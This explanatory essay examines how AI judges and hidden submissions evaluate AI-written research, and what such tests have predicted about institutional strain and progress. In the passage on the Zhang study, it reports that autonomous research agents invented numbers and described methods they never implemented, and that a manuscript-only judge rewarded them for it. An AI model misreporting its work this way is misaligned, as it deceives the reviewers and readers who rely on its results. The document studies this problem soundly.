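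In October 2026 the best two models earned 65% of the available points on Epoch's tasks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer or competing models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore earn most of the points on a task and still produce work that an employer would not accept, which helps explain why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree.

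### AI judges in place of people

Human experts are expensive even when they consent to judge AI work, so researchers increasingly use AI judges instead. The AI Scientist paper introduces an Automated Reviewer, built to grade more papers than any workshop would agree to assess. A language model writes five reviews of each paper, then acts as a senior reviewer and decides whether to accept it.

Yamada and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with those ICLR had made. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives 50%. For the human comparison, they used the NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

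| Judge | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Human reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |

The model could have seen decisions on the older papers during training, but not those on the papers from 2025. Its balanced accuracy was only three points lower on the 2025 papers, which is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably explain little of its performance.

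On the newer papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had the same balanced accuracy, but the humans rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The Automated Reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for human reviewers when most of the papers are weak, as AI-written papers may well be. If 5% of a system's papers deserved acceptance, then at the rates in the table the Automated Reviewer would accept 54% of all the papers, and about one in thirteen of those would deserve it. The human reviewers would accept 19%, and about one in eight would deserve it.

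The team then used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that the AI Scientist had written using language models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). With the latest models, the average paper came close to the standard for a workshop. Yamada and colleagues take this as strong evidence that future versions will be much better.

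Leniency alone would not produce this trend, since a judge equally lenient to every model would still rank them correctly. The larger risk is that newer models write more convincingly and a judge that sees only the manuscript mistakes better prose for better science.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) shows how large that mistake can be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three commercial agents brief guidelines and 13 computer science topics, and had each agent write three papers on every topic. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly $9 each. Two kinds of AI judge then assessed them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript, while the other judge could also inspect the code and the records of the experiments.

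| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and records | Papers that did not match the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly above the 5.42 that the same judge gave the average human submission to ICLR. Checking the code removed that advantage and most of Claude Code's lead over Codex. The last column comes from the researchers' own inspection, in which they found invented numbers and descriptions of methods that the agents had never implemented.

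The manuscript-only judge was also bad at telling good human papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the AI judge scored them only 0.25 points higher. When scores differ this little between good and bad work, a system can easily match the human average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reaches the standard of a leading conference. The evidence for fabrication is strong, because reported numbers can be checked against the experiment's records. The comparison with human papers is weaker, because nobody checked the code behind those papers, and some of them would presumably have lost points too. No conference reviewed the AI papers, and human reviewers who saw only the manuscripts might have accepted a few of them, as reviewers did with the AI Scientist's flawed paper.

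Project APE, at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, compares AI papers with published ones. Its agents download public data, evaluate economic policies and write up the results. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares papers two at a time, favoring new questions and credible methods. The human papers come from two leading American Economic Association journals, according to *Project APE* (2026), a catalogue entry on the project.

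*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) analysed 981 AI papers and 41 human ones from the tournament. The human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743 and the AI papers 1263. By the usual Elo formula, a paper rated 1743 would beat one rated 1263 about 94% of the time. An AI judge therefore doesn't always favour AI work. But the human papers had already passed some of the toughest peer review in economics, so the gap doesn't show how the AI papers compare with an average economist's. The judge may also have seen some of the published papers, or discussions of them, in training.

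Zampa also measured how crowded each paper's topic was, using about 1.7 million economics abstracts. AI papers did better on well-studied topics, but human papers showed no such pattern. One explanation is that agents work best when they can imitate many earlier papers, and another is that the judge prefers familiar topics. The lack of a pattern among the human papers is some evidence against the second, but 41 papers are too few to rule it out. If agents are better on familiar topics, a high average score would poorly predict how well they do original research. The project carries a warning against using its papers to make policy.

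### What followed the early results

The Reading exams suggested in 2023 that universities could not rely on unsupervised assessment. That warning proved correct, and by late 2026 England's regulator was demanding secure assessment. The Reading study is hard to score as a forecast, though, because it helped bring about the move to secure assessment at its own university.

The same tests were poor predictors of AI's limits. Scarfe and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 got low marks on the final-year module because it had trouble with abstract reasoning, and Alimardani concluded from his law exam that AI was far from replacing people in such demanding work. But by spring 2025, o3 was earning A+ grades in law exams at Maryland. Similarly, Claude solved nothing in two difficult hacking contests in April 2025, but within a year many competitors thought that no team could do well in a major qualifier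 without AI.

A pass seems to be a more reliable forecast than a failure. Newer models can usually do what older ones did, but a weakness in one model is poor evidence of a weakness in the next. A pass that depended on human selection, though, may not recur in ordinary use.

The AI Scientist's workshop paper suggested that reviewers would face more pressure and that machine science would improve. Yamada and colleagues warned that automated papers could overwhelm peer review. They also argued that once a machine-learning technique begins to work, even badly, it can surpass people within a few years. Submissions did surge. STOC's roughly doubled for 2027, to 1,665, and *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS had 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023.

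Gartenberg and colleagues also have the most detailed figures for a single journal, *Organization Science*, which they edit. It received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The editors ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions and attribute nearly all of the increase to AI-written text. Some people who used AI would presumably have submitted a paper without it, so the detector can't show exactly how many extra papers AI caused.

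By January 2026, the average reading-ease score was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. The score depends on word and sentence length, so the drop does not prove that the research was worse, and the editors' decisions are more informative about its quality.

| Share of AI text in the abstract, by Pangram's score | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
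|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% is probably a little too low. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that the journal sent to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because they were still under review. If those do as well as the ones with a decision, the figure will rise to about 4.7%, still well below the rate for human-written papers.

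Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly did not recognise the AI writing. If so, the journal's records are an accidental blind test with hundreds of AI-written papers and no unreported failures. But when the editors compared papers by the same author with more and less AI text, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so much of the link may come from differences between authors who rely more on AI and those who rely less on it.

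AI-written abstracts began to increase soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more than two years before the AI Scientist's papers went to reviewers, so the workshop test was not an early warning of this surge. By the time of the test, the journal's own submissions were already better evidence of the surge than any hidden test.

The prediction about machine science came true in a different field and by a different route. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. The AI Scientist's workshop paper gave little reason to expect either result. OpenAI's success in AtCoder's programming finals was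 a better indication, because software can check proofs, as it checks answers in the contest.

### Strain and value

A hidden submission is better suited to forecasting strain on an institution than to forecasting scientific or economic value. Strain grows when work is cheap to produce and good enough that someone has to assess it, even if it is wrong. Suppose a paper costs $9 to produce, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and has a 3% chance of acceptance. An author would spend about $300 per acceptance on average, and the journal would have to handle about 33 submissions for each one. AI submissions can therefore overwhelm editors even at a pass rate that would look like failure in a test of ability.

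How many people submit AI-assisted work depends on more than the models' capability. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in selected journals. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward staff for papers that count toward the ranking. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had similar earlier records. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions increased more at the schools that had responded to the ranking than at the matched schools. Both groups had access to the same models, so a test of the models could not have predicted the difference.

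Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that universities should judge scholars by their best few contributions. If they did, submissions might fall even as AI improved.

The value of a piece of work depends on whether it is correct and whether anyone can use it. Peer reviewers can misjudge correctness, as they did with the AI Scientist's best paper, and can only guess at usefulness. Mathematical proofs are unusual because a computer can check them completely, so in mathematics a benchmark with definite answers can come close to measuring the valuable part of the work.

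Productivity is also hard to forecast from hidden tests, because it depends on people working with AI, whereas most of these tests try to measure AI alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The tools are now far out of date, but the trial shows that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that the agents solved 15% more problems per hour with it. An employer could not have used a coding benchmark or a hidden exam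 to predict which of these results to expect.

### The record of benchmarks and forecasters

Benchmarks predicted AI's mathematical progress better than the hidden tests did. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scores 18 months of forecasts about AI. He reports that by September 2026, the month before the local smoothing proof, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

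People were much worse at predicting the benchmark itself. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected 32% by the end of 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had already reached $100 billion in July.

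Customers choose to pay, so revenue is a closer measure of economic value than a test score. Todd's findings are therefore some evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's usefulness as well as its abilities, but the findings do not show how much customers gained from what they bought. Eighteen months of mostly rapid growth also favour the boldest forecasters, who could do badly if progress slows.

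Epoch's experience suggests that forecasts about real jobs have the same problem. When its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work in February 2026, AI failed every task, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, the best models scored about two thirds of the points on Epoch's larger set of tasks. They still fell short of an employee's standard, and the change is not an exact measure of progress because the two sets of tasks differ.

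There are far too few cases to say which kind of test predicts better. In three broad areas (exams, peer review and contests), hidden tests were followed by strain on the institutions involved. Even if all three count as successful forecasts, the true success rate could be as low as 29% at the 95% confidence level. The three are also not really independent, because the same few families of language models caused the change in each. For GDPval, the only direct evidence here is a correlation across 19 departments.

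Almost none of the testers stated beforehand what their result implied for a later year, so anyone looking back can choose the outcome that fits. Future testers could easily fix this. When a team registers how many AI papers it plans to submit, it could also predict how many submissions the same conference will receive two years later and how many of the accepted papers other researchers will reproduce.
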